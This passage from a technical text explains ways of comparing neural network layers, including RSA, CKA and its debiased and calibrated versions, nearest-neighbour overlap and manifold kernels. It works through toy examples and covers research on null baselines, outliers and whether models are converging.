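The measures so far find or train a map between the neurons of two layers. Other measures need no map because they compare how the layers arrange the same inputs, meaning which images or sentences each layer places close together and which far apart. For n inputs, a layer's arrangement fits in an n × n table with an entry for each pair of inputs, whatever the number or order of the neurons. The tables for two layers have matching rows and columns, so an analyst can compare them entry by entry.

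### Representational similarity analysis

The approach comes from neuroscience, where matching units is even harder than in neural networks. A brain scan records the activity of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and nobody knows in advance which voxel should correspond to which neuron in a computer model. *Representational geometry* points out that matching them generally requires a separate set of experimental data. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008, does not require voxels and neurons to be matched.

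RSA summarises each brain region or network layer in a representational dissimilarity matrix. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic form, a square table with the stimuli in the same order along both sides. The diagonal is zero, and every other entry is the dissimilarity between the responses to two stimuli. The analyst then correlates one matrix with another. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used 118 images, with one 118 × 118 matrix for each layer of an image network, one for each brain region in the scans and one for each millisecond of magnetic recordings. Each matrix covers 6,903 pairs of images.

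RSA requires choosing how to compare two inputs within a layer and how to compare the resulting tables. Klabunde and colleagues call these the inner and outer similarity functions. The inner function largely determines the invariances, because a change to the representation that doesn't alter the table cannot alter the score. Euclidean distance is invariant to rotation and translation. One minus the correlation between two inputs' activations across neurons is invariant to reordering the neurons but not to rotation, because a rotation changes each input's average activation.

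Both choices can change the score a great deal, as the toy matrices X and Y show. In X, the distance is 2 between inputs 1 and 2, 2 between inputs 3 and 4, and √2 for each of the other four pairs. In Y, these distances are 4, 2 and √5. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of six distances is 0.53, while the Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks, is 0. Applying the Spearman correlation to the inner products instead, a version that Williams and colleagues describe, gives 0.98. The rotated copy Z scores 1 against X under all three measures.

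This example exaggerates the problem because it has only six pairs. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared activity in each brain region across people and with models. Replacing the Pearson correlation with Spearman's barely changed the results, and the two sets of regional scores correlated at 0.99.

### From Gram matrices to CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, works the same way but uses inner products instead of distances. It starts with the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. For the toy layers, the block of K for inputs 1 and 2 has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, as does the block for inputs 3 and 4. In L, the block for inputs 1 and 2 has 4 on the diagonal and −4 off it, and the block for inputs 3 and 4 is the same as in K. All other entries in both matrices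 are 0.

The next step is centring, which subtracts the row and column means from each matrix:

K̄ = HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

Here 1 is a column of ones. Centring K gives the same result as subtracting each neuron's mean before computing K. Without centring, two layers can appear similar only because their activations share an offset. Suppose each layer has a single neuron, with activations 11, 9, 10, 10 in one layer and 10, 10, 11, 9 in the other. The two neurons are uncorrelated, but all the entries of both Gram matrices lie between 81 and 121, and the matrices' normalised overlap is 0.99. After centring, the overlap is 0. Layers that end in a ReLU are prone to this problem because their activations are never negative.

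The overlap of the two centred matrices is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a statistical test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(K̄L̄) / (n − 1)²

The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries in K̄ and L̄. The toy matrices are already centred. The four entries for inputs 1 and 2 contribute 4 each and the four for inputs 3 and 4 contribute 1 each, for a total of 20. Dividing by 9 gives an HSIC of 2.22.

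HSIC depends on the size of the activations, so doubling everything in Y would quadruple it. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by each matrix's overlap with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. K's overlap with itself is 8 and L's is 68, with square roots of 2.828 and 8.246. The CKA between X and Y is therefore 20 / (2.828 × 8.246), or about 0.86, whereas CCA gave 1. Between X and Z, CKA is exactly 1. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially a measure of the angle between two Gram matrices. If each centred matrix is written as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For X and Y, that angle is 31 degrees.

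The normalisation makes a large practical difference. Kornblith and colleagues tested how often each measure matched a layer in one of ten image networks with its counterpart in the others. HSIC was correct 22.2% of the time, and CKA 99.3%.

There is a second way to compute the overlap, using neurons instead of inputs. A trace stays the same when the last matrix in a product moves to the front, so for centred X and Y

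tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared inner products over all pairs of neurons, one from each layer. In the example, YᵀX has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sum is 16 + 4 = 20, as before. The overlap of the Gram matrices therefore also measures how strongly the neurons of the two layers vary together, without matching individual neurons across layers.

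YᵀX does not have to be square, so the layers can have different widths. For example, the single neuron with activations 1, −1, 0, 0 has a CKA of 0.71 with X and 0.97 with Y. Unlike a regression score, CKA is the same in both directions. The identity also saves computation, because a Gram matrix for 5,000 inputs has 25 million entries, while YᵀX for two layers of 512 neurons has only 262,144.

Linear CKA has older names. Statisticians know it as the RV coefficient, from 1976, or as Tucker's congruence coefficient, from 1951.

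### Other kernels and large datasets

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and the inner product is the simplest one. Linear CKA, which uses it, detects only linear relations between neurons. If one neuron has activations −1, 0, 1 on three inputs and another has 1, 0, 1, the second is the square of the first, but their linear CKA is 0. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel can detect such relations:

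k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

This kernel gives a value near 1 to pairs of inputs that are close together and near 0 to pairs that are far apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance, so a small σ makes the score depend mainly on small distances. With σ equal to the median distance, the two neurons above have an RBF CKA of 0.26.

Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance in each layer, so uniformly scaling a layer's activations doesn't change the score. In their layer-matching test, fractions of 0.4 and 0.8 did about as well as the linear kernel, but accuracy fell to 80.6% at a fraction of 0.2. They found little difference between the two kernels in most experiments and used the linear one by default.

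The results are similar partly because RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows. For a large σ, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ². The squared distance equals Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, and centring removes everything that is constant along a row or a column. This leaves the centred Gram matrix divided by σ², and the normalisation cancels the σ². Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) warn in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* that RBF results with an untuned bandwidth may therefore share the weaknesses of linear CKA. The same algebra shows how closely CKA is related to RSA. Centred squared distances are −2 times the centred inner products, so CKA gives the same score whether both layers are described by squared distances or by inner products.

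The plain calculation keeps the activations for the whole dataset in memory, which is difficult for wide and deep networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, instead split the inputs into batches of 256. For each batch, they computed the HSIC between the two layers and the HSIC of each layer with itself. They averaged each quantity over all the batches before forming the ratio. Ordinary HSIC would make the result depend on the batch size, so they used an unbiased estimator that leaves out the diagonals of the Gram matrices. They also proved that the batch version converges to the value for the full dataset.

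### Strong directions dominate the score

The CKA formula does not show how much each part of a representation contributes. To see this, split each centred Gram matrix into its principal directions:

XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ

Each uᵢ is a unit vector that holds one pattern of activity across the probe inputs, and λᵢ is proportional to the variance of the layer along that direction. The vectors vⱼ and values μⱼ do the same for Y. The trace of uᵢuᵢᵀvⱼvⱼᵀ is ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩², the squared correlation between the two patterns. Multiplying out the overlap gives

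CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances. The mean squared CCA correlation uses the same double sum without the weights, Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁. CKA therefore resembles a CCA that gives more weight to high-variance directions. SVCCA and PWCCA also aim to emphasize these directions, but CKA treats the two layers symmetrically and needs no matrix decomposition.

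CKA gives far more weight to high-variance directions. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions that hold 99% and 1% of its variance, and a second layer is identical except that unrelated content of equal variance replaces the weak direction. Only the strong direction matches, so the overlap between the layers is 99² = 9,801. Each layer's overlap with itself is 99² + 1² = 9,802, so CKA is 9,801/9,802, or about 0.9999. The mean CCA correlation is 0.5, because one of the two directions matches. The squared Procrustes distance, with both layers scaled to unit norm, is 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, where 2 would mean no relation.

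The table extends the example. The replacement is always uncorrelated with everything in the original layer and has the same variance as the content it replaces.

| Unchanged | Replaced | CKA | Mean CCA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction with 99% of the variance | One direction with 1% | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| One direction with 90% | One direction with 10% | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
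| One direction with 1% | One direction with 99% | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| One direction with 50% | 100 directions with 0.5% each | 0.990 | 0.01 | 1 |

CKA can distinguish a layer that kept 99% of its variance from one that kept 1%, but CCA cannot. However, CKA barely changes in the bottom row, where half the variance is new, because it squares the variances, and 100 weak directions then count for almost nothing next to one strong direction. A CKA of 0.99 can therefore mean that two layers are nearly identical, or only that they share their strongest direction. Procrustes distance is more sensitive to this change because it weights matching directions by the square root of the product of their variances.

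Real networks can come close to the bottom row. Nguyen and colleagues compared the layers within individual image networks of different widths and depths, and the CKA heat maps of the wider and deeper networks showed a large bright block. In each layer of the block, a single principal direction held most of the variance, and this direction hardly changed from layer to layer. When they removed it from the activations, the block almost disappeared. In networks without a block, the strongest direction held a much smaller share of the variance, and its similarity across layers looked little like the CKA heat map.

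To see what produces the score, an analyst can multiply each principal direction uᵢ of one layer by the other layer's Gram matrix and check whether the result still points the same way. Kornblith and colleagues did this for two networks trained from different random starts to sort images into ten classes. Mainly the strongest directions still pointed the same way. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, the two networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

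CKA's emphasis on strong directions also makes its scores differ from RSA's in practice, though only slightly in the one direct comparison on brain data. In *Shared representations in brains and models*, the regional scores from CKA and Pearson-based RSA correlated at 0.91. CKA scored the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a visual region, higher than RSA did and early visual areas lower, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

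### Comparing nearest neighbours

RSA and linear CKA use every pair of inputs, including pairs of unrelated inputs, while local measures use only each input's nearest neighbors. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used a local measure to argue that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They reported that CKA showed only a very weak trend, and suggested that its definition of alignment may be too strict because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

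Their measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, the analyst finds the k closest inputs in each layer, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and computes the average share that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs in the two sets instead of by k. If two sets of ten neighbours share five, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. It helps to check which one a paper reports. In their summary of measures, Huh and colleagues describe theirs as intersection over union, which is Jaccard, but their formula divides by k. Rank similarity, another variant, also accounts for the order of the shared neighbours.

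These measures detect some things that CKA misses. In a small example, two layers each have one neuron, and the eight inputs form two groups that are far apart.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | −100 | −101 | −110 | −111 |
| Layer B | 100 | 110 | 101 | 111 | −100 | −110 | −101 | −111 |

In layer A, the nearest neighbour of input 1 is input 2, but in layer B it is input 3. Every other input also has a different nearest neighbour in the two layers, so the overlap at k = 1 is 0. CKA is 0.996 because nearly all the variance lies between the two groups, and the groups are the same in both layers. In a real classifier, the groups might be the classes, and the arrangement within a group might reflect differences between images of the same class. CKA could then be high for two networks that group images by class in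 the same way but arrange the images within each class differently.

Neighbour overlap depends on k. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it goes to 1 as k approaches the size of the set, since every input then has all the others as neighbours. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with 1,024 images and their captions. They gave the images to the image network and the captions to the language model. This is possible because the measure needs only a known pairing between the rows of the two tables.

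Huh and colleagues also define a measure that lies between neighbour overlap and CKA, called centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA). It is computed like CKA, but the overlap includes a pair of inputs i and j only if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both layers:

Align(K, L) = Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j) K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ, where α(i, j) is 1 for such pairs and 0 otherwise

CKNNA(K, L) = Align(K, L) / √( Align(K, K) · Align(L, L) )

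When k covers the whole set, CKNNA becomes CKA. Replacing every product K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ with 1 turns the sum in Align into the neighbour overlap multiplied by nk. As Huh and colleagues lowered k, making the measure more local, the trend towards greater alignment in more capable language models became clearer. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), CKNNA rose steadily with k, but the order of the model pairs stayed almost the same. Rankings at different values of k may therefore agree even when the scores are not comparable.

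### Spanning trees and manifolds

Topological measures compare how the inputs connect as a distance threshold rises. At a threshold of zero, each input is its own group. As the threshold rises, links appear between inputs that are close enough, and groups merge until one remains. The links that caused the mergers form a minimum spanning tree, which joins all the inputs with the smallest total link length. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the overlap between two layers' trees as a global counterpart to neighbour overlap.

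Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question how global this measure is. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Across 136 pairs of an image model and a language model, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared, so the tree overlap mostly repeated the neighbour overlap at k = 1. In nearly all the pairs, there were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but it remained unresolved whether their number grew with model size.

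Manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), introduced by Islam and colleagues, keeps the CKA formula but changes the kernel. It assumes that the inputs lie on a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of activations. Each input gets nonzero weights only for its k nearest neighbours, with larger weights for closer ones. The method scales the weights to the same total for every input, which limits the influence of isolated points. It then centres the rows of the kernel matrix but not the columns.

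MKA has been tested on artificial shapes with known relations. In one test, 500 points lay on five concentric rings, which were merged one at a time into a single ring. A good measure should show less similarity to the original after each merge. MKA did so for every k tested, but RBF CKA with the median distance as bandwidth did not. Representation Topology Divergence, a topological distance that Barannikov and colleagues introduced in 2022 and used on the same shapes, also tracked the merging. In another test, two clouds of points moved further apart without changing shape. CKA and the topological distance both showed a loss of similarity, while MKA settled at a constant, higher score. CKA was not necessarily wrong here, since an analyst may want to compare the distance between the clouds.

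On the ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank for image models, but CKA was clearly better for language models. On graph networks, MKA did about as well as other local methods. These results support using a local measure alongside CKA rather than replacing CKA everywhere.

### Why neighbour overlap and CKA can disagree

The choice between local and global measures affects the debate over whether models are converging. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison of image and language models with 204 pairs. They corrected each score for the level the measure reaches when one model's inputs are shuffled. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends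 on short distances, showed no alignment after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

Shi and colleagues examined how two layers could have perfect neighbour overlap and a low CKA. If the distances between inputs differ in size between the two layers but keep the same order from shortest to longest, every input has the same neighbours in both layers, and the spanning tree is also the same. CKA can still fall, in extreme cases almost to zero, because it uses the sizes of the distances.

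Noise can produce the opposite pattern, lowering neighbour overlap a lot and CKA only slightly. If independent random noise with variance σ² is added to the squared distances, and the centred distances had variance ς² without it, CKA for a large set of inputs is multiplied by about 1/√(1 + σ²/ς²). Noise with a tenth of the variance therefore lowers CKA by only about 5%. Neighbour overlap depends on how many inputs the noise moves into or out of each input's k nearest. When many inputs lie close to that boundary, a little noise can replace many neighbours, as the swaps did in the eight-input example.

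Shi and colleagues found little support in real models for the order-preserving explanation, although it would fit Gröger and colleagues' results well. They fitted a straight line between the squared distances in the image model and those in the language model, then let the line bend in any way that preserved the order. In the median pair, the extra flexibility explained only 0.04% of the mismatch at one of the two depths they tested and 0.12% at the other. Most of what the straight line left unexplained came from differences in the order of the distances. These results do not rule out every order-preserving difference, because a straight line with an offset can lower CKA.

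Shi and colleagues offer another reason for the lost CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers before applying their correction, and the correction for CKA can grow faster with model size than the score does. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers at a fixed depth, the correction did not change the trend's sign in any of the four families they tested. Some of these families have only three sizes, so the individual trends are weak evidence, but the results leave open whether models also converge in their global geometry.

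Preprocessing can reverse the trend for both kinds of measure. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before scaling each row to unit length. With this preprocessing, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ language models were more similar to image models. The correlation between model size and similarity was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the rows without limiting extreme activations, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92.

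Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the link between a language model's performance and its overlap with image models weakened on larger sets. Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 with k fixed at 10, and the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. This is partly because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer, so the measure tests agreement over shorter distances. When they increased k in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly constant, with scores for k = 10 and k = 100 within 4% of each other. Overlaps from probe sets of different sizes are therefore comparable only if k is the same fraction of each set.

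## How sampling, width and outliers distort the scores

Like neighbour overlap, CKA depends on the number of probe inputs. Two unrelated layers can have a CKA of 0.95 if they are wide and there are few inputs. A single unusual input can also pull the CKA of two nearly identical layers towards zero. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated layers would score on the same inputs.

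### The score that unrelated layers get

The null baseline is the score a measure gives to unrelated representations. To find it for standard CKA, let X and Y each have n rows and p columns of independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1.

The numerator of CKA is ‖XᵀY‖², the sum of p² squared inner products, one for each pair of a neuron in X and a neuron in Y. Each inner product is a sum of n independent terms with variance 1, so its expected square is n. The numerator is therefore about np².

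The denominator is ‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖, and both factors have the same expected size. Each of the n diagonal entries of XXᵀ is the squared length of a row, about p, and adds p² to the sum of squares. Each of the roughly n² other entries is an inner product of two different rows and adds about p. The denominator is therefore about np² + n²p, which gives

CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n)

At a width of 4,096 with 200 inputs, the baseline is about 0.95, almost entirely because of the diagonals of the Gram matrices. In a random layer of large width p, an input's inner product with itself is about p, but its inner product with another input is typically only about √p. Both Gram matrices are therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes them similar to each other.

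Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a slightly more exact version for layers of widths p₁ and p₂:

CKA ≈ √( p₁/(p₁ + n + 1) · p₂/(p₂ + n + 1) )

The bias also makes real similarity hard to detect. Gröger and colleagues constructed pairs of random layers that share part of their signal, so that their CKA would be ρ² with unlimited inputs. They proved that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever ρ is. Repeating the calculation above for these layers gives a score of about (p + nρ²)/(p + n). With p = 4,096 neurons and n = 200 inputs, layers with a true CKA of 0.25 would score 0.965, and unrelated layers would score 0.953.

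### Why real activations can score far lower

The formula assumes that a layer varies equally in all p directions. Real layers concentrate their variance in a few. The participation ratio measures how many directions a layer effectively uses:

D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. D equals p if all the variances are equal, and 1 if one direction accounts for all the variance. With unequal variances, the same derivation gives a baseline of about D/(D + n), so the effective dimension D replaces the width. The table compares two layers of 4,096 neurons, and the value of 40 is only an example.

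| Probe inputs | Baseline if D = 4,096 | Baseline if D = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.008 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |

Researchers have long found that the effective dimension of hidden layers is far below the number of neurons (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022, *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*). This is why REEF, a method for testing whether one language model derives from another, can give unrelated models scores well below 0.95. The baseline can also change from layer to layer within one network, which alone can produce a pattern in a heat map.

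### Debiased CKA

If the diagonals cause the bias, the obvious remedy is to leave them out. Let K₀ and L₀ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of ones. The unbiased estimator of HSIC, which Song and colleagues derived, is

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [ tr(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK₀L₀1 / (n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

The first term is the overlap of the two matrices, and the other two do the centring. Debiased CKA is the usual ratio with HSICᵤ in all three places. It ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and unrelated layers score slightly above or below zero. A small negative value is ordinary sampling error and does not mean the layers are opposites.

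Debiasing removes the average inflation but not the random error, which is large for small samples. Debiased CKA is exactly 1 for the toy matrices X and Y, which have four inputs, even though their geometries differ.

Murphy and colleagues first tested the estimator on noise. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 Gaussian matrix with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, from 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula above, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

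Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks with brain scans of three people, using 720 images. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses across images. Standard CKA hardly changed, while debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correct pairing. Debiased CKA also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, standard CKA was again positive, but debiased CKA showed no alignment. The team thinks cleaner recordings might show some.

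In the scans, a difference in size can also look like a difference in similarity. The brain regions had between 60 and 1,104 voxels. If the data were pure noise, the formula would give the largest region a baseline score 2.8 times that of the smallest when each is compared with the same network layer.

Shuffled brain data scored differently from Gaussian noise of the same shape, even when the noise matched each voxel's mean and variance. Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA is sensitive to a general pattern typical of brain data. A difference in effective dimension may be a simpler explanation, because voxels in a region tend to vary together and independent noise does not.

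### How far a few inputs can move the score

Outliers are a separate problem, and more inputs do not reliably cure it. Davari and colleagues considered a centred layer X and a copy in which some of the inputs move a distance c in one direction. They proved that as c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s² · √D

where ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their average activation in X, and s² is the average squared length of a row of X. The limit exists because one pattern comes to dominate the copy's Gram matrix, namely which inputs moved and which did not. CKA then measures only how closely the geometry of X follows the same split.

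Moving one input away from the rest changes the geometry in the same way as moving the rest away from it, so ρ is 1/n for a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 40 and an outlier whose original length was average, the limit is 0.0006, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved.

The outlier must move far to have this effect. If it moves in a direction in which the layer otherwise varies little, its contribution to the Gram matrix, c², matches that of all the other inputs combined when c² = ns²/√D. In the example, c is then about 40 times the typical length of a row, and CKA is about 0.7. The cosine used in the angular shape metric would still be about 0.93, and neighbour overlap would barely change because one input appears in few neighbour lists.

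Debiased CKA also resists a single outlier, because the outlier's large entry in the Gram matrix is its inner product with itself, which lies on the diagonal that debiasing excludes. It doesn't resist two outliers that move together, because their inner product with each other is just as large and lies off the diagonal.

A smaller shift is enough to lower CKA when a whole group of points moves. Davari and colleagues drew 20,000 points from two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube further away. The points within each cube kept their arrangement, but linear CKA and RBF CKA with the median distance as bandwidth both soon fell below 0.2. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of a fifth of the median did not change, but such a narrow kernel is also worse at matching corresponding layers.

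One test used the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Shifting the activations for all images of one class, in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes, reduced the CKA between the original and shifted activations to nearly zero. A single linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90% accuracy. A later layer can ignore such a shift completely if its weights are perpendicular to its direction.

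Outliers can also raise the score. If two layers both map the same few inputs far from the rest, those inputs dominate both Gram matrices, and CKA is high regardless of how the layers represent the other inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found large blocks of high similarity in the heat maps of wide and deep networks, and later traced them to a few dominant inputs with similar features.

### Heat maps made to order

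Davari and colleagues also showed that a network can be trained to produce almost any CKA heat map. They took a classifier with 85.9% accuracy and continued training it to keep its outputs close to the original ones while moving the CKA between its layers towards a target map.

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
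| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% |

Other target maps were pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and the network reproduced them closely while its accuracy stayed at or above 85.3%. A network five times the normal width could produce the heat map of a narrow one, with accuracy falling by half a percentage point.

Davari and colleagues examined how the network with uniformly similar layers had met its target, and found that training had moved part of one class far away from everything else. Their theorem describes this method, although they had not built it into the training.

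Ordinary training does not optimize for a particular heat map, so these results do not discredit comparisons between networks that the same team trained in the same way. They matter more for models of unknown origin, such as those downloaded from a public repository, and most when whoever released the model would benefit from a misleading score.

### Very large activations in language models

In some language models, a few neurons produce activations hundreds of times larger than the others, often on particular tokens such as the first in a text. The effect of these large values on CKA depends on how much they vary between probe inputs.

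Centring removes a neuron's huge value if that value is the same on every input. But suppose the neuron averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50, while the layer's other 4,095 neurons are independent, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After centring, it still has a variance of 2,500, or 38% of the layer's total. CKA squares the variances, so this neuron accounts for over 99.9% of the layer's overlap with itself, and the score depends very little on the other neurons.

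Scaling each row to unit length can help, but it matters whether the analyst scales before or after centring. If scaling comes first, every row points almost entirely along the large neuron, so the neuron's value is close to 1 on all inputs and centring removes nearly all of it. Centring first removes much less. For example, in a row where the neuron is 100 above its average, it still supplies about 70% of the squared length. If only some inputs have the huge value, neither order removes it, but after scaling, no two rows can be more than a distance of 2 apart, which limits the effect of a single outlier.

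Averaging over tokens can also make a neuron's average activation depend on text length. If a neuron has a value of 1,000 on the first token and ordinary values elsewhere, the first token contributes 50 to the average of a 20-token text and 5 to that of a 200-token text. Two models with such neurons could look alike mainly because their averages both vary with text length.

These choices can reverse a conclusion, as they did when Shi and colleagues compared BLOOMZ models with image models. A simple check is to recompute the score without the few neurons that have the largest variance and see whether it stays about the same.

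### Calibrating a score by shuffling the inputs

Debiased CKA corrects one measure. In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues proposed a method that works for any measure with a known maximum. It estimates the null baseline from the data by breaking the link between the two layers:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one layer and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, for example 200.
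3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s, and take the one 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. For K = 200, this is the 191st.
4. Report the calibrated score, which is (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s is above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

A perfect match still scores 1. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, but 0.56 if it is 0.10. The share of the K + 1 scores that are at least as high as s also serves as a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the layers are unrelated.

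If the layers are unrelated, every pairing of their rows is equally likely, so the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds for any width and any distribution of activations, but it fails if the rows come in groups, such as several tokens from the same text. The analyst then has to shuffle in a way that keeps the groups intact. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. For CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card. They are fast because each one only reorders a Gram matrix that has already been computed.

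For single pairs of layers, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. The method also confirmed the effect of width in real networks. Among image models from the same family, always compared on 1,024 images, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

Neighbour overlap needs much less correction. Unrelated layers share neighbours only by chance. With k neighbours drawn from n − 1 candidates, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs, regardless of layer width.

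### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. Even if no pair is related, the expected highest score rises with the number of pairs. Gröger and colleagues prove that its excess over the average is at most proportional to √(log M) for M pairs. Deeper models can therefore look more similar just because they have more layers.

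Their correction repeats the search after each shuffle. It applies the same new order to all layers of one model, recomputes the whole heat map and records the maximum. The threshold is set from these maxima. Calibrating each cell separately and then taking the maximum does not work. In simulations with unrelated layers, the result still grew with depth.

Gröger and colleagues used this correction in their comparison of image and language models, described earlier. The table adds more measures and gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its highest similarity to an image model.

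| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from 48 model pairs, and the others from 204. Debiasing alone lowered the correlation for CKA from 0.86 to 0.65, which suggests that width explains part of the apparent global convergence. The rest of the trend disappeared once the search over layers was also calibrated. When video models replaced image models, neighbour overlap again rose with model size, but calibrated CKA did not.

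Calibration removed the trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs still scored above chance at the 5% level on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore attribute much of the reported global convergence, but not the local agreement, to width and depth.

### Can the correction remove too much?

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum can itself change a trend. This can happen because the layer pair with the highest real score may not have the highest chance score. Suppose one pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.40. Calibrated alone, the first pair gets 0.44. Calibrating the maximum over both pairs raises the threshold to at least 0.40, which lowers the score to 0.17 or less.

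Chance scores grow with effective dimension, so this penalty applies to a model if any of its layers has a high effective dimension, even a layer that played no part in the reported score. If larger models have more such layers, the penalty grows with model size. Shi and colleagues could predict the reversal they saw in the LLaMA-1 family, described earlier, from each model's features, without comparing it to another model.

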